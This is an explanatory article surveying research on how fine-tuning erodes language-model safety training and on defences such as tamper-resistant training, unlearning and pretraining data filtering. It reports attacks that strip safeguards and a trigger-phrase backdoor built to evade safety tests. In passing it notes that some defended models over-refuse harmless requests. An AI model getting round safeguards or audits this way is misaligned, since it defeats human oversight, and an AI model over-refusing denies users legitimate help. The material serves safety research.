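At the start of fine-tuning, Δₜ is zero and the weight is 1, as in normal training. As a token becomes likelier than it was in the original model, Δₜ turns negative and the weight shrinks, faster when βₜ is large. The researchers set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token has become 7.4 times likelier (Δₜ = −2), its weight is 0.04 if it is one of tokens two to five, but 0.90 if it comes later. The opening of the answer therefore stays close to the original, while the rest can change freely.

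The table gives harmfulness rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning. The method that protects the first tokens also raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps.

| Method | 100 harmful examples | Conversation summaries | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 88.9% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with a gradual start | 89.4% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Deeper safety training, then ordinary fine-tuning | 55.2% | 2.1% | 3.8% |
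| Protected first tokens | 4.6% | 3.2% | 3.2% |

Starting fine-tuning gradually prevented most of the accidental damage without hurting performance on the customer's task, but it did not protect against harmful data. Deeper safety training also worked better against accidental damage than against harmful data, though the difference was smaller. Protecting the first tokens was the only method that worked in both cases, and it reduced performance on some tasks. Llama's accuracy on maths problems after fine-tuning was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% using the ordinary method. Applying the strong limit to every token instead of the first few cut that accuracy to 2.1%, which is good evidence that the opening tokens are special.

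Fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't always weaken safety training either. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT started at 1.8% and never went above 2.9% under ordinary fine-tuning on the same harmless datasets. The GSM8K maths problems did little harm to Gemma or Llama-2 but substantially weakened the newer models in *RefusalGuard*. A customer therefore can't judge the risk from the subject of the data and has to test the fine-tuned model.

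Later work has extended safety training deeper into the response. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method at positions 20 to 100. The paper gives this as the reason the model better resists attacks that supply the start of an answer. Resisting these attacks is much easier than resisting fine-tuning on harmful data.

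### What the host of a fine-tuning service can do

Protecting the first tokens works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning agrees to do it. A provider of hosted fine-tuning can impose it on every customer, but a publisher of open weights can only recommend it or try to make the weights resist fine-tuning before releasing them. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen methods for making weights resistant. A provider that hosts the fine-tuning has several easier options.

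**Screening the data.** Microsoft checks customers' training data on its Azure service and fails the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. In 2023, OpenAI's screening let through all 100 of the harmful examples that Qi and colleagues submitted. GPT-4, used as a judge, caught all 100, so better screening was possible. But GPT-4 caught none of the ten examples that encouraged obedience. Screening for harmful content also can't prevent safety training from weakening by accident, because the data in those cases contains nothing harmful. Screening sometimes blocks honest customers too. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complains that the service rejected a dataset in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged nothing.

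The provider can mix safety examples, which are harmful requests paired with refusals, into the customer's data. In the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones cut the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. The reduction was smaller for Alpaca, where 500 safety examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7% and 1,000 did no better. No mixture restored the original level of safety. *DataRx* found that adding safety examples at random gave very inconsistent results, and that harder examples worked better than easy ones. Changing the training method may be more reliable. The method in *Learning to Stay Safe* held attack success to between 1% and 9% when 1% to 9% of the data was harmful.

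Testing the fine-tuned model can catch accidental weakening of its safety training that data screening misses, but an attacker can hide the damage from the test. Qi and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase. It gave harmful answers to 4.2% of the standard test requests, and to 63.3% of them when they added the phrase.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tried to detect malicious fine-tuning by giving an AI agent the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one. They tested it on five harmless fine-tunes of OpenAI models and eight malicious ones, all eight of which had passed OpenAI's own checks. With the best set of tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the malicious cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. An agent that could only question the two models detected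 1.4%. Access to the training data therefore matters a great deal, but a publisher of open weights never sees the data others use to fine-tune its model.

When attacks are rare, even a 1% false alarm rate means that most flagged customers are honest. If 10 out of 10,000 jobs were malicious, the agent would catch about six of them and flag about 100 honest customers. The 1% is also a rough figure, since it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. Egler and colleagues add that some of these false alarms weren't really errors, because the agent had noticed that harmless training had accidentally weakened the model's refusals.

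According to *Safety checks*, OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models and can block users or whole organisations that repeatedly break its rules. A host can also change its tests at any time. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a dataset that had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one, and a reply says that OpenAI had issued an update to prevent a recurrence.

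Hosted fine-tuned models also expire, whereas altered copies of Llama-2 have no end date. OpenAI's *Deprecations* schedules the shutdown of fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model from the 2023 experiments, for October 23, 2026. The company is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning business. It stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

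### Erosion by the developer's own training

Developers also keep training their models to add abilities or fix faults, and the same loss function could in principle weaken refusals there too. The nearest direct evidence is again from 2023, when Qi and colleagues connected Llama-2-7b-Chat to an image encoder and fine-tuned it on LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset of questions about pictures. Developers were then building models that could process images in much the same way. The model's harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 18.8%, but Qi and colleagues did not repeat the safety training afterwards, which a developer could do.

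The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), however, claims major improvements over Google's earlier open-weight Gemma models in every category of content safety, with few unjustified refusals. Google ran these tests itself and compared finished models from different generations. The results show that refusals can improve from one release to the next, but not whether some stages of training weakened them and later stages repaired the damage.

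## Can safeguards be built to survive changes to released weights?

After releasing a model's weights, a publisher has none of the options that a fine-tuning host has. It prepares the model once, and an attacker who wants to remove the safeguards then chooses the data, the method and the length of training. Several research groups have tried to build safeguards that survive such attacks. Most of those that other groups have tested either failed or weakened as the attack continued.

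A developer can't solve the problem just by training for longer, because the attacker goes second. If the developer prepares a model for 1,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning, an attacker can run 2,000. Zloczower and colleagues therefore adopt a check from older research on adversarial attacks, which is to double the length of an attack and see whether it succeeds more often. Few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

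### Anchoring and self-destruction

A useful attack has to produce a model that complies with harmful requests and is still competent. Twelve of the fifteen defenses that Zloczower and colleagues survey use *anchoring*, which is meant to stop harmful training from making the model harmful. The other three use *self-destruction*, which lets the training proceed but is meant to make it ruin the model's general abilities.

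Nearly all of these methods add something to an ordinary loss,

L_align(θ) = L_s(θ) + L_c(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights. L_s is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and L_c is low when it does well on ordinary tasks. The additions follow four templates. The commonest tries to make refusals hold under small disturbances:

L(θ) = max_{δ in Δ} L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ).

Training with this formula teaches the model to behave well even under the most damaging disturbance δ within a set limit Δ. The number λ sets how strongly training also emphasizes ordinary competence. The Vaccine method disturbs the model's activations, the signals that pass between its layers. The VAA method disturbs the weights and concentrates on whichever group of safety examples the model currently handles worse.

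This protects the model only within the limit. If the limit is a distance of 1, and each step of malicious fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.01 in the same direction, the weights reach the limit after 100 steps. Further steps move them into a region the loss never covered.

### RepNoise: scrambling the internal signals

The next template tries to remove what an attacker would build on:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ).

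L_h is low when the model predicts harmful answers well, so the minus sign rewards the model for predicting them badly. R_purge is low when the model's activations on harmful text contain little usable structure. The full objective trains the model to stay safe and competent, to be bad at harmful answers, and to lose the internal signals it would need to relearn them. The numbers α and β set the balance among these goals.

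*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) introduced RepNoise, the best-known method of this type. RepNoise includes the purge because a model can become bad at giving harmful answers by changing mainly its last layers, while its earlier layers keep everything needed to recover that ability. Each round of RepNoise training does three things.

1. It adjusts the weights to keep the model's predictions on harmless text accurate.
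2. It makes the model's predictions on harmful text worse.
3. At each layer, it compares the activations on harmful text with random noise and makes them more alike. If the two were identical, the activations would carry no information about the text, and later layers would have nothing to work with.

Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on Llama-2-7b-chat by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful answers at three learning rates. A classifier then scored the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1. The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model ended between 0.08 and 0.13. The defence had little effect on general ability; accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 46% to 45%. The protection disappeared when the researchers kept the first ten layers unchanged during RepNoise training, which supports their view that the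 defence has to reach deep into the network.

The RepNoise paper also reported several weaknesses. Higher learning rates, more data, or harmful questions from a collection the method had not trained on could still defeat it. Harmless fine-tuning could also weaken it. After training on one of five harmless datasets, the RepNoise model reached a harmfulness score of 0.27 under an attack, compared with 0.08 without that training. This matters because many people download open-weight models to fine-tune them.

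### TAR: training against simulated attacks

A developer can also rehearse the attack before release:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ).

Training simulates an attack on the model, which gives the altered weights θ′, and penalises the original weights for unwanted behaviour in the attacked model. The strategy is anchoring if the penalty R applies when the attacked model no longer refuses, and self-destruction if it applies when the attacked model is still competent. CTRAP, a self-destruction method, trains the attacked model to produce a fixed error token in ordinary conversation.

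*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) introduces the best-known anchoring method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance).

1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning.
2. Pick an attack from a prepared set and fine-tune a copy of the model with it.
3. Measure how well the safeguard has survived in the attacked copy.
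4. Work out which change to the copy's weights would improve that result, and apply the change to the original model. This is an approximation, since calculating exactly how the original weights affect the outcome of a whole attack may not be feasible.
5. Average the changes over several attacks, add a term that keeps the model's activations on harmless text close to what they were, and repeat.

Step 3 was hard to get right. An earlier approach rewarded the model for making the attacker's loss as high as possible, but the model learned to raise it sharply for the attacker's first few steps, and then the attack recovered. For dangerous knowledge, TAR instead rewards high entropy, meaning the attacked model spreads its probability evenly over the possible next tokens. In the published example, this eventually worked throughout simulated attacks of 64 steps.

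Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B with WMDP, multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Random guessing scores 25%. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU subjects outside the restricted one.

| Subject | WMDP, no defence | WMDP, TAR before attack | WMDP, TAR after attack (average) | Other subjects, no defence → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
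| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

After the same attacks, four earlier methods ended between 61.3% and 66.0% on biosecurity, so TAR looked like a large advance. But it also made the model noticeably worse at everything else. The published paper claims resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps across as many as 26 attacks. An earlier version claimed up to 5,000 steps and 28 attacks.

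### SEAM: tying harmful ability to competence

The remaining template needs no simulated attack:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ).

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, a method that keeps a model safe and competent but arranges its weights so that getting better at harmful answers makes it worse at everything else. SEAM does this by controlling gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction.

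Let *g_a* be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and *g_b* the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. If an attacker takes a small step of size η to reduce the harmful loss, the harmless loss changes by approximately

−η (g_a · g_b) = −η |g_a| |g_b| cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. When they point the same way, cos φ is 1, and the attack improves the model's ordinary work as well. At right angles, cos φ is 0, and the attack leaves ordinary work alone. When they point in opposite directions, cos φ is −1, and every step towards harmful answers damages ordinary ones. SEAM trains the model to bring cos φ as close to −1 as it can.

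The full loss is

L = L_ul + αL_up + βL_sd.

L_ul trains the model to predict harmful answers badly, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model along the way. L_up is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and L_sd is cos φ. Training takes 500 steps, each using a small batch of harmful answers, one of refusals and one of harmless answers. Calculating exactly how cos φ depends on billions of weights would take too much computation, so Wang and colleagues estimate this by moving the weights very slightly and measuring how the gradients change.

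Before any attack, SEAM lowered Llama-2-7b's average score on four general tests only from 51.6% to 50.8%. The standard attack, which used 1,000 harmful examples and 250 steps, failed to make the model harmful at low learning rates. At the highest rate, it reduced the general score to below 30%, close to guessing on some of the tests. When Wang and colleagues removed L_sd from the training, attacks left the general score largely intact, which is good evidence that the opposed gradients cause the collapse.

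They count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10% while the general score stays above 30%, and they report that none succeeded in their main series. But one narrowly succeeded in another experiment, in which they trained SEAM on seven categories of harm and attacked it with the others. The weakest attack left the model at 11.7% harmfulness with a general score of 49.7%. The undefended model reached 27.1% under the same attack, so SEAM still helped. Stronger attacks destroyed the defended model, as intended.

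Wang and colleagues leave for future work a harder test, in which the attacker trains the model for a particular harmful task while trying to preserve its other abilities. They tried some attacks of this general kind, including mixing harmful examples with ordinary ones, and SEAM resisted them. A determined attacker who knew about the trap would probably use stronger attacks than the ones they tested.

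### Repeating the tests

To study durability, Qi and colleagues repeated the published tests of RepNoise and TAR on the models that each method's developers had released. They also consulted both groups to check that they had reproduced the methods correctly.

For RepNoise, Qi and colleagues kept the original code, data and settings, and changed only the order of the training examples. The original code always used the same order, so it always produced the same result. With the examples shuffled, they ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range they found, but that range was wide. At the two higher learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

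The same thing happened to TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two attacks failed completely and a third brought accuracy on the biosecurity questions back to about 45%. But over five runs, the best result for each of the three was above 60%, not far below the original model's accuracy. In *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) also found that the same attack on TAR succeeded from some random starting points and failed from others.

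A defence that stops most attempts can still offer weak protection, because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. If each attempt has a 30% chance of working, five independent attempts give a 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% chance of at least one success.

Other small changes made the attacks more reliable. Both defences did worse when Qi and colleagues used a popular training program instead of the inventors' own. TAR also did worse under a slightly different training schedule. Qi and colleagues think this is because the first few steps of an attack in the original tests produced enormous gradients, which seem to have disrupted the model's weights before the attack could make progress. The new schedule avoided this, and the attack then recovered most of the lost accuracy every time. If they are right, TAR worked more by disrupting certain training runs than by protecting against harmful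 training in general.

Both methods also seem to have left the harmful information in the model. Fine-tuning TAR on the harmless text that its makers had used to preserve the model's other abilities largely restored its accuracy on the biosecurity questions. Fine-tuning RepNoise on 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions, which conflicts with Rosati and colleagues' report that RepNoise could withstand similar harmless data. Even without an attack, the first released version of TAR scored over 45% on the biosecurity questions when the testers used the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, compared with about 25% when they asked the questions as plain text. A later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

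Qi and colleagues also object to averaging over attacks. In the version of TAR's evaluation they examined, 20 of the 28 biosecurity attacks were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset. Only two used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, and both broke the safeguard. An average can hide such failures. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be 27.9%, which looks like near-perfect protection even though an attacker could get the dangerous model by using either of those two attacks.

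These problems extend beyond those two methods. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard tests covering 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering, cites an assessment that defence papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of tampering steps. According to that assessment, outside testers put the best resistance achieved so far at several hundred steps.

### What happens when the attacker keeps training

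Defences might do better if they were better built and properly tested, and Zloczower and colleagues tried to give them that chance. They built six defences (Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and a version of unlearning) on each of four models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. For four of the defences, they chose settings that balanced low harmfulness against general ability. They then fine-tuned every defended model on the same 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and attacked the undefended models in the same way.

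The attack was deliberately simple, using one dataset and one ordinary loss, and was not tailored to any of the defences. Each run lasted three epochs (passes through the data), or 3,375 steps, and the researchers tested the model at 21 points along the way. They scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automated judge that rates, from 0 to 1, how useful an answer is for the harmful request. They measured general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

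Harmfulness rose between release and the end of the run in all 72 defended runs, by 0.372 on average and by between 0.022 and 0.520 in individual runs. The defences made no practical difference on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one ended at 0.528.

Counting any rise at the end of a run is a lenient test, since the 72 include an increase of 0.022, which would be of little use to anyone. The runs differed a good deal, as these four at the highest learning rate show.

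| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | rose to a peak of 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

The worst result for a defender was Vaccine on Llama-2, where the attacked model became both harmful and more capable. CTRAP is meant to make harmful training destroy the model, but Zephyr with CTRAP lost only 0.073 of its general score while becoming very harmful. Qwen3 with VAA did end in something like self-destruction, although VAA is an anchoring method. Qwen3's final score of 0.255 is about what random guessing among four options would give.

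VAA on Zephyr is the clear exception, staying below 0.07 at every measured point for all three learning rates. But its general score at release was 0.425, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr. The defender had damaged the model more before release than three epochs of attack did afterwards. That may be acceptable for some purposes, but few people would choose it if the undefended version were available.

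The experiment has limits, most of which Zloczower and colleagues point out. They ran each attack once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs, and that variation mattered a lot for RepNoise and TAR. They used a single dataset, and they measured general ability with questions that they had also used to help choose the settings for four of the defences. The attacks stopped at three epochs, so nobody knows whether VAA on Zephyr would survive six. None of the six defences they tested follows RepNoise's template, and neither TAR nor SEAM was among them. The result therefore doesn't directly refute the three methods described above, though their survey gives a reason to expect the same outcome. Each method prepares for only some kinds of attacker, and nothing enforces the protection after release.

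*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models designed to resist fine-tuning, including one with a self-destructive safeguard, are still vulnerable to tampering that needs no training.

### How to measure resistance

Rosati and colleagues define resistance as the smallest number of training steps that takes a model past a chosen level of harm. This is the survival time *T*, measured in the attacker's training steps. A test that stops after 250 steps can show only that *T* was greater than 250 steps for that attack.

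Zloczower and colleagues recommend *cost curves*, which plot harmfulness and general ability against the amount of training the attacker has done, so that readers can see the results of any given amount. The curves should include an undefended model under the same attack. On Llama-3.1, this comparison shows that the defence changed final harmfulness by about 0.01. Without it, the final score of 0.52, on a scale that goes up to 1, might suggest that the defence was still partly working.

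Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, compress the whole curve into one number. At each step *t* of an attack, they multiply safety by capability:

TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t).

Safety is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The *tamper resistance integral* is the area under this curve over an attack of *T* steps:

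TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt.

The published scores all lie between 0 and 1, so they can be read as averages over the attack. Multiplying the two quantities at each step keeps a ruined model from scoring well just because it gets every question wrong, including the dangerous ones.

A hypothetical example shows why the whole curve matters. Two models are attacked for 500 steps. Each has a constant capability of 0.6, and its safety falls from 0.7 to 0.3 when its safeguard breaks, which happens at step 400 in the first model and step 50 in the second. If the score is capability times safety, a test at the end of the attack gives both models 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Averaged over the whole attack, the first model scores 0.6 × (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.37 and the second scores 0.6 × (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.20.

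Dahlgren and Muhamed scored eleven models under four kinds of attack, each 500 steps long. TAR came last, with 0.145 in their table (their text gives 0.161). It kept accuracy on dangerous material very low, but the model's general abilities collapsed. A Llama 3 model defended by latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations during training, scored 0.321. They describe it as better than the undefended baseline, which scored 0.316, but that difference is too small to mean anything, since changing the number of examples per training step moved the baseline's score by 0.022. The baseline was also a later model, Llama 3.1.

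A more basic problem is that the integral scores a model as safe if it never knew much biology, whether or not anyone protected it. The top two places went to Phi-3-Mini and Qwen3 1.7B, small models with no special defence against tampering, so a high score isn't evidence of a good safeguard. The integral also averages over the whole attack, but an attacker can save the model at every stage and keep the best copy. For judging security, it is more useful to report the earliest point at which the model is both harmful and competent in the most successful of many runs, and to compare it with the same point for the undefended model. The integral is better suited to comparing versions of the same model under the same attack.

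### What a delay is worth

Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defences mostly delay malicious fine-tuning instead of preventing it. Some may not even delay it, because in most of the defended runs harmfulness rose during the first epoch, as it did in the undefended model.

A substantial delay would still have some value. Rosati and colleagues consider a defence viable if removing it takes more steps than the attacker has the time or computing power to run. Tamirisa and colleagues set an upper limit, since an attacker with a large fraction of the resources needed for pretraining could train a model without safeguards instead. One percent of the training run for gpt-oss-120b would be 21,000 hours of chip time, and a safeguard that took that much computing to remove would stop most individuals and many small groups.

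Several hundred steps fall far short of this. If each step takes two seconds on the attacker's hardware, a defence that raises the number of steps from 100 to 500 lengthens the attack from about three minutes to about 17. That might deter someone who is only curious, but it wouldn't deter a serious attacker.

Delay is also less useful for open weights than for a hosted model, because the publisher can't use the extra time to repair other people's copies. The delay lasts only until the most capable attacker willing to share removes the safeguard and posts the altered model, because everyone else can then download it.

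The case for these methods is stronger when nobody is attacking. Qi and colleagues argue that a defence which fails against determined attackers may still keep ordinary users from removing safeguards by accident, and that this would be real progress as long as its developers claimed no more than that. Their result with 100 harmless examples suggests that RepNoise doesn't yet do this reliably, but the researchers had picked types of examples already known to weaken refusals, so the data wasn't typical of what a customer would use.

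A safeguard's modest benefit has to be weighed against how much it degrades the model for everyone else. RepNoise lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU by about one percentage point, which a publisher might reasonably accept for a little extra protection. TAR's biosecurity version lowered accuracy in other subjects by 12.6 points. That loss would affect every honest user for as long as they used the model, while the safeguard would only make an attacker do a few extra runs.

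## Does leaving knowledge out of a model last longer than teaching it to refuse?

Methods such as TAR are meant to block access to abilities that a model already has. If a developer instead filters the dangerous text out before pretraining, the model never learns the material, and an attacker has to find it and teach it to the model. In experiments this protection has usually lasted longer than the alternatives, but undoing it takes little computing. How well it holds depends mostly on how hard the missing material is to get.

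### Filtering before training

The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered in two stages to remove material related to biological weapons.

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms go straight into the training data. About 92% passed at this point, which keeps the filter cheap.
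2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, reads the rest and decides which to remove.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so for the main part of pretraining they skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the blocklist had flagged, 8.42% of the total. They used the classifier for only one version of the model, and only for the last 50 billion of its 550 billion training tokens.

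The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. To measure the models' knowledge of dangerous biology, O'Brien and colleagues first had to fix the WMDP test, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They kept 868 questions that three other models couldn't answer correctly from the answer options alone. They also used 1,076 questions in a format where the model rates each answer without being shown the others, and on these the filtered models scored close to chance.

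They then fine-tuned the models on the same collection of sensitive documents for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, which fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful text.

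These models were weak by current standards. Training stopped once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original WMDP questions. A better attack might have succeeded sooner.

### Unlearning and relearning

Unlearning is meant to achieve the same result without a new pretraining run. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the method researchers most often use for comparison, fine-tunes the finished model to move its activations on unwanted text towards a random direction while keeping its activations on other text unchanged. Researchers usually test unlearning with a *relearning attack*, in which they fine-tune the model on the unwanted subject and measure how quickly the knowledge returns.

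Unlearned knowledge tends to return very quickly. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) used a method called NPO to make Zephyr-7B unlearn biosecurity, which lowered its accuracy on WMDP questions to 26%, about the level of guessing. Accuracy rose to 51% after three epochs of relearning, and to 63% in a run with 60 relearning examples. Sixty examples could hardly teach a model that much biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been there. The paper's own method held accuracy at 26% for three epochs, but this attack was much shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

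Attackers may not need text on the same subject to restore knowledge that a model has unlearned. *BLUR* (2025) reports that models which had unlearned a set of medical articles regained some of the articles' biosecurity knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless, general-purpose data.

Testing a model straight after unlearning can also favour the wrong method. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), the methods that looked best before a relearning attack let it recover the most knowledge, on three different models. Some of that recovery can be misleading, though, because the attack may partly repair a broken model. One method had damaged Zephyr so badly that the attack also raised its general accuracy from 26% to 55%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) addresses a related problem by comparing versions that start from nearly the same accuracy on the unwanted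 subject, and its proposed addition still reduced what the attacker recovered.

Filtering has beaten RMU in direct comparisons, but by very different margins. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from small models trained on Wikipedia. The model treated with RMU matched an unprotected model on biology after 13 million tokens of fine-tuning on the subject, while the filtered model took 85 million. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and an ordinary document filter lasted 1.5 times as long as RMU. The "more than ten times" in *Deep Ignorance* is the top of the range. The studies differed in subject, filter strictness and measure of recovery, any of which could explain the spread.

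### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

An experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* helps explain why unlearning is so easy to reverse. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs matched the English-only model's almost perfectly on text in both languages. But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, so its weights must have kept something that its outputs didn't show.

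A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the English-only model, later learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called *distillation*, and this result suggests a way to make unlearning last. The developer first suppresses the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then distils the suppressed model into a fresh one. The old model's outputs never show the hidden ability, so the new model doesn't learn it. This slowed relearning with all three unlearning methods that Lee and colleagues tried, in some cases to nearly the pace of a model trained on filtered data.

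Distilling into a completely fresh model costs a lot of computing, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it. If θ is the suppressed model's weights and N is random noise, the repair starts from

(1 − α)θ + αβN.

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40% of its old value and gains a little noise. The damaged model then learns to imitate the undamaged one. A larger α makes the removal last longer, but the repair also takes more time. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60% to 80% as much computing.

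That is a fairly modest saving. The method's greater advantage is that it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while a filter has to judge all of it. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so unlearning first would add little cost for them.

The evidence from realistic models is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, and it slowed relearning of the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. But the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, and other methods offered a similar balance of protection and general ability. The researchers suspect they repaired the model on too little text, about 0.015% of the amount in its original training data.

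### Finer filters and active suppression

A document filter has to keep or drop whole documents. If a farming article has one paragraph on animal disease, the filter must either keep that paragraph or lose the whole article. Rathi and Radford instead used a classifier that labels each token. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject, intact. In one version, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

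At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The 7,000-fold gap greatly overstates the computing an attacker would need, because fine-tuning can use only medical text, which contains much more medicine than the web pages in the original data. Undoing the placeholder version took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU.

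Filtering tokens didn't stop the model from learning to refuse. After the same refusal training, the placeholder model declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

O'Brien and colleagues went beyond leaving knowledge out and mixed deliberately false biology into the last phase of training, hoping the model would learn wrong answers. The false biology made little difference to relearning and often raised scores on the biology questions, perhaps because it still taught the model how such questions work.

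Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with a simpler approach. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one reversed step on some of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting them. The table shows how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed to make each model match an unfiltered one.

| Protection | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
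|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Document filter, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Token filter | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filter with suppression during training | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression lasted 20 times as long as filtering alone in the larger model, with almost no loss in predicting general text. Its lead over token filtering disappeared when Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack and tested the models on medical questions.

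Every number in the table is small. Even 2.09 million tokens is about one ten-thousandth of the larger model's pretraining text. Shilov and colleagues used 260,000 tokens in a single fine-tuning step, more than Glarou and Jaggi's attacker needed to completely undo document filtering. But the two studies' absolute numbers aren't really comparable, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts articles from PubMed, a medical database, and the unfiltered model they used as the target had trained on web pages. Some of the attacker's quick progress may therefore have come from learning the style of medical papers rather than medicine.

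### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Another approach lets the model learn the dangerous material but controls which part of the network stores it. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the general idea of sending the updates from chosen data to a chosen part of the network. Shilov and colleagues' version is called selective gradient masking.

1. Reserve a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. For biology, they reserved one of 32 attention heads (units that relate each token to others) and 64 of 4,096 other units.
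2. When the training text is clearly about biology, update only the reserved part.
3. When it is clearly about something else, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
4. When the label is uncertain, train normally.
5. After training, set the reserved part to zero.

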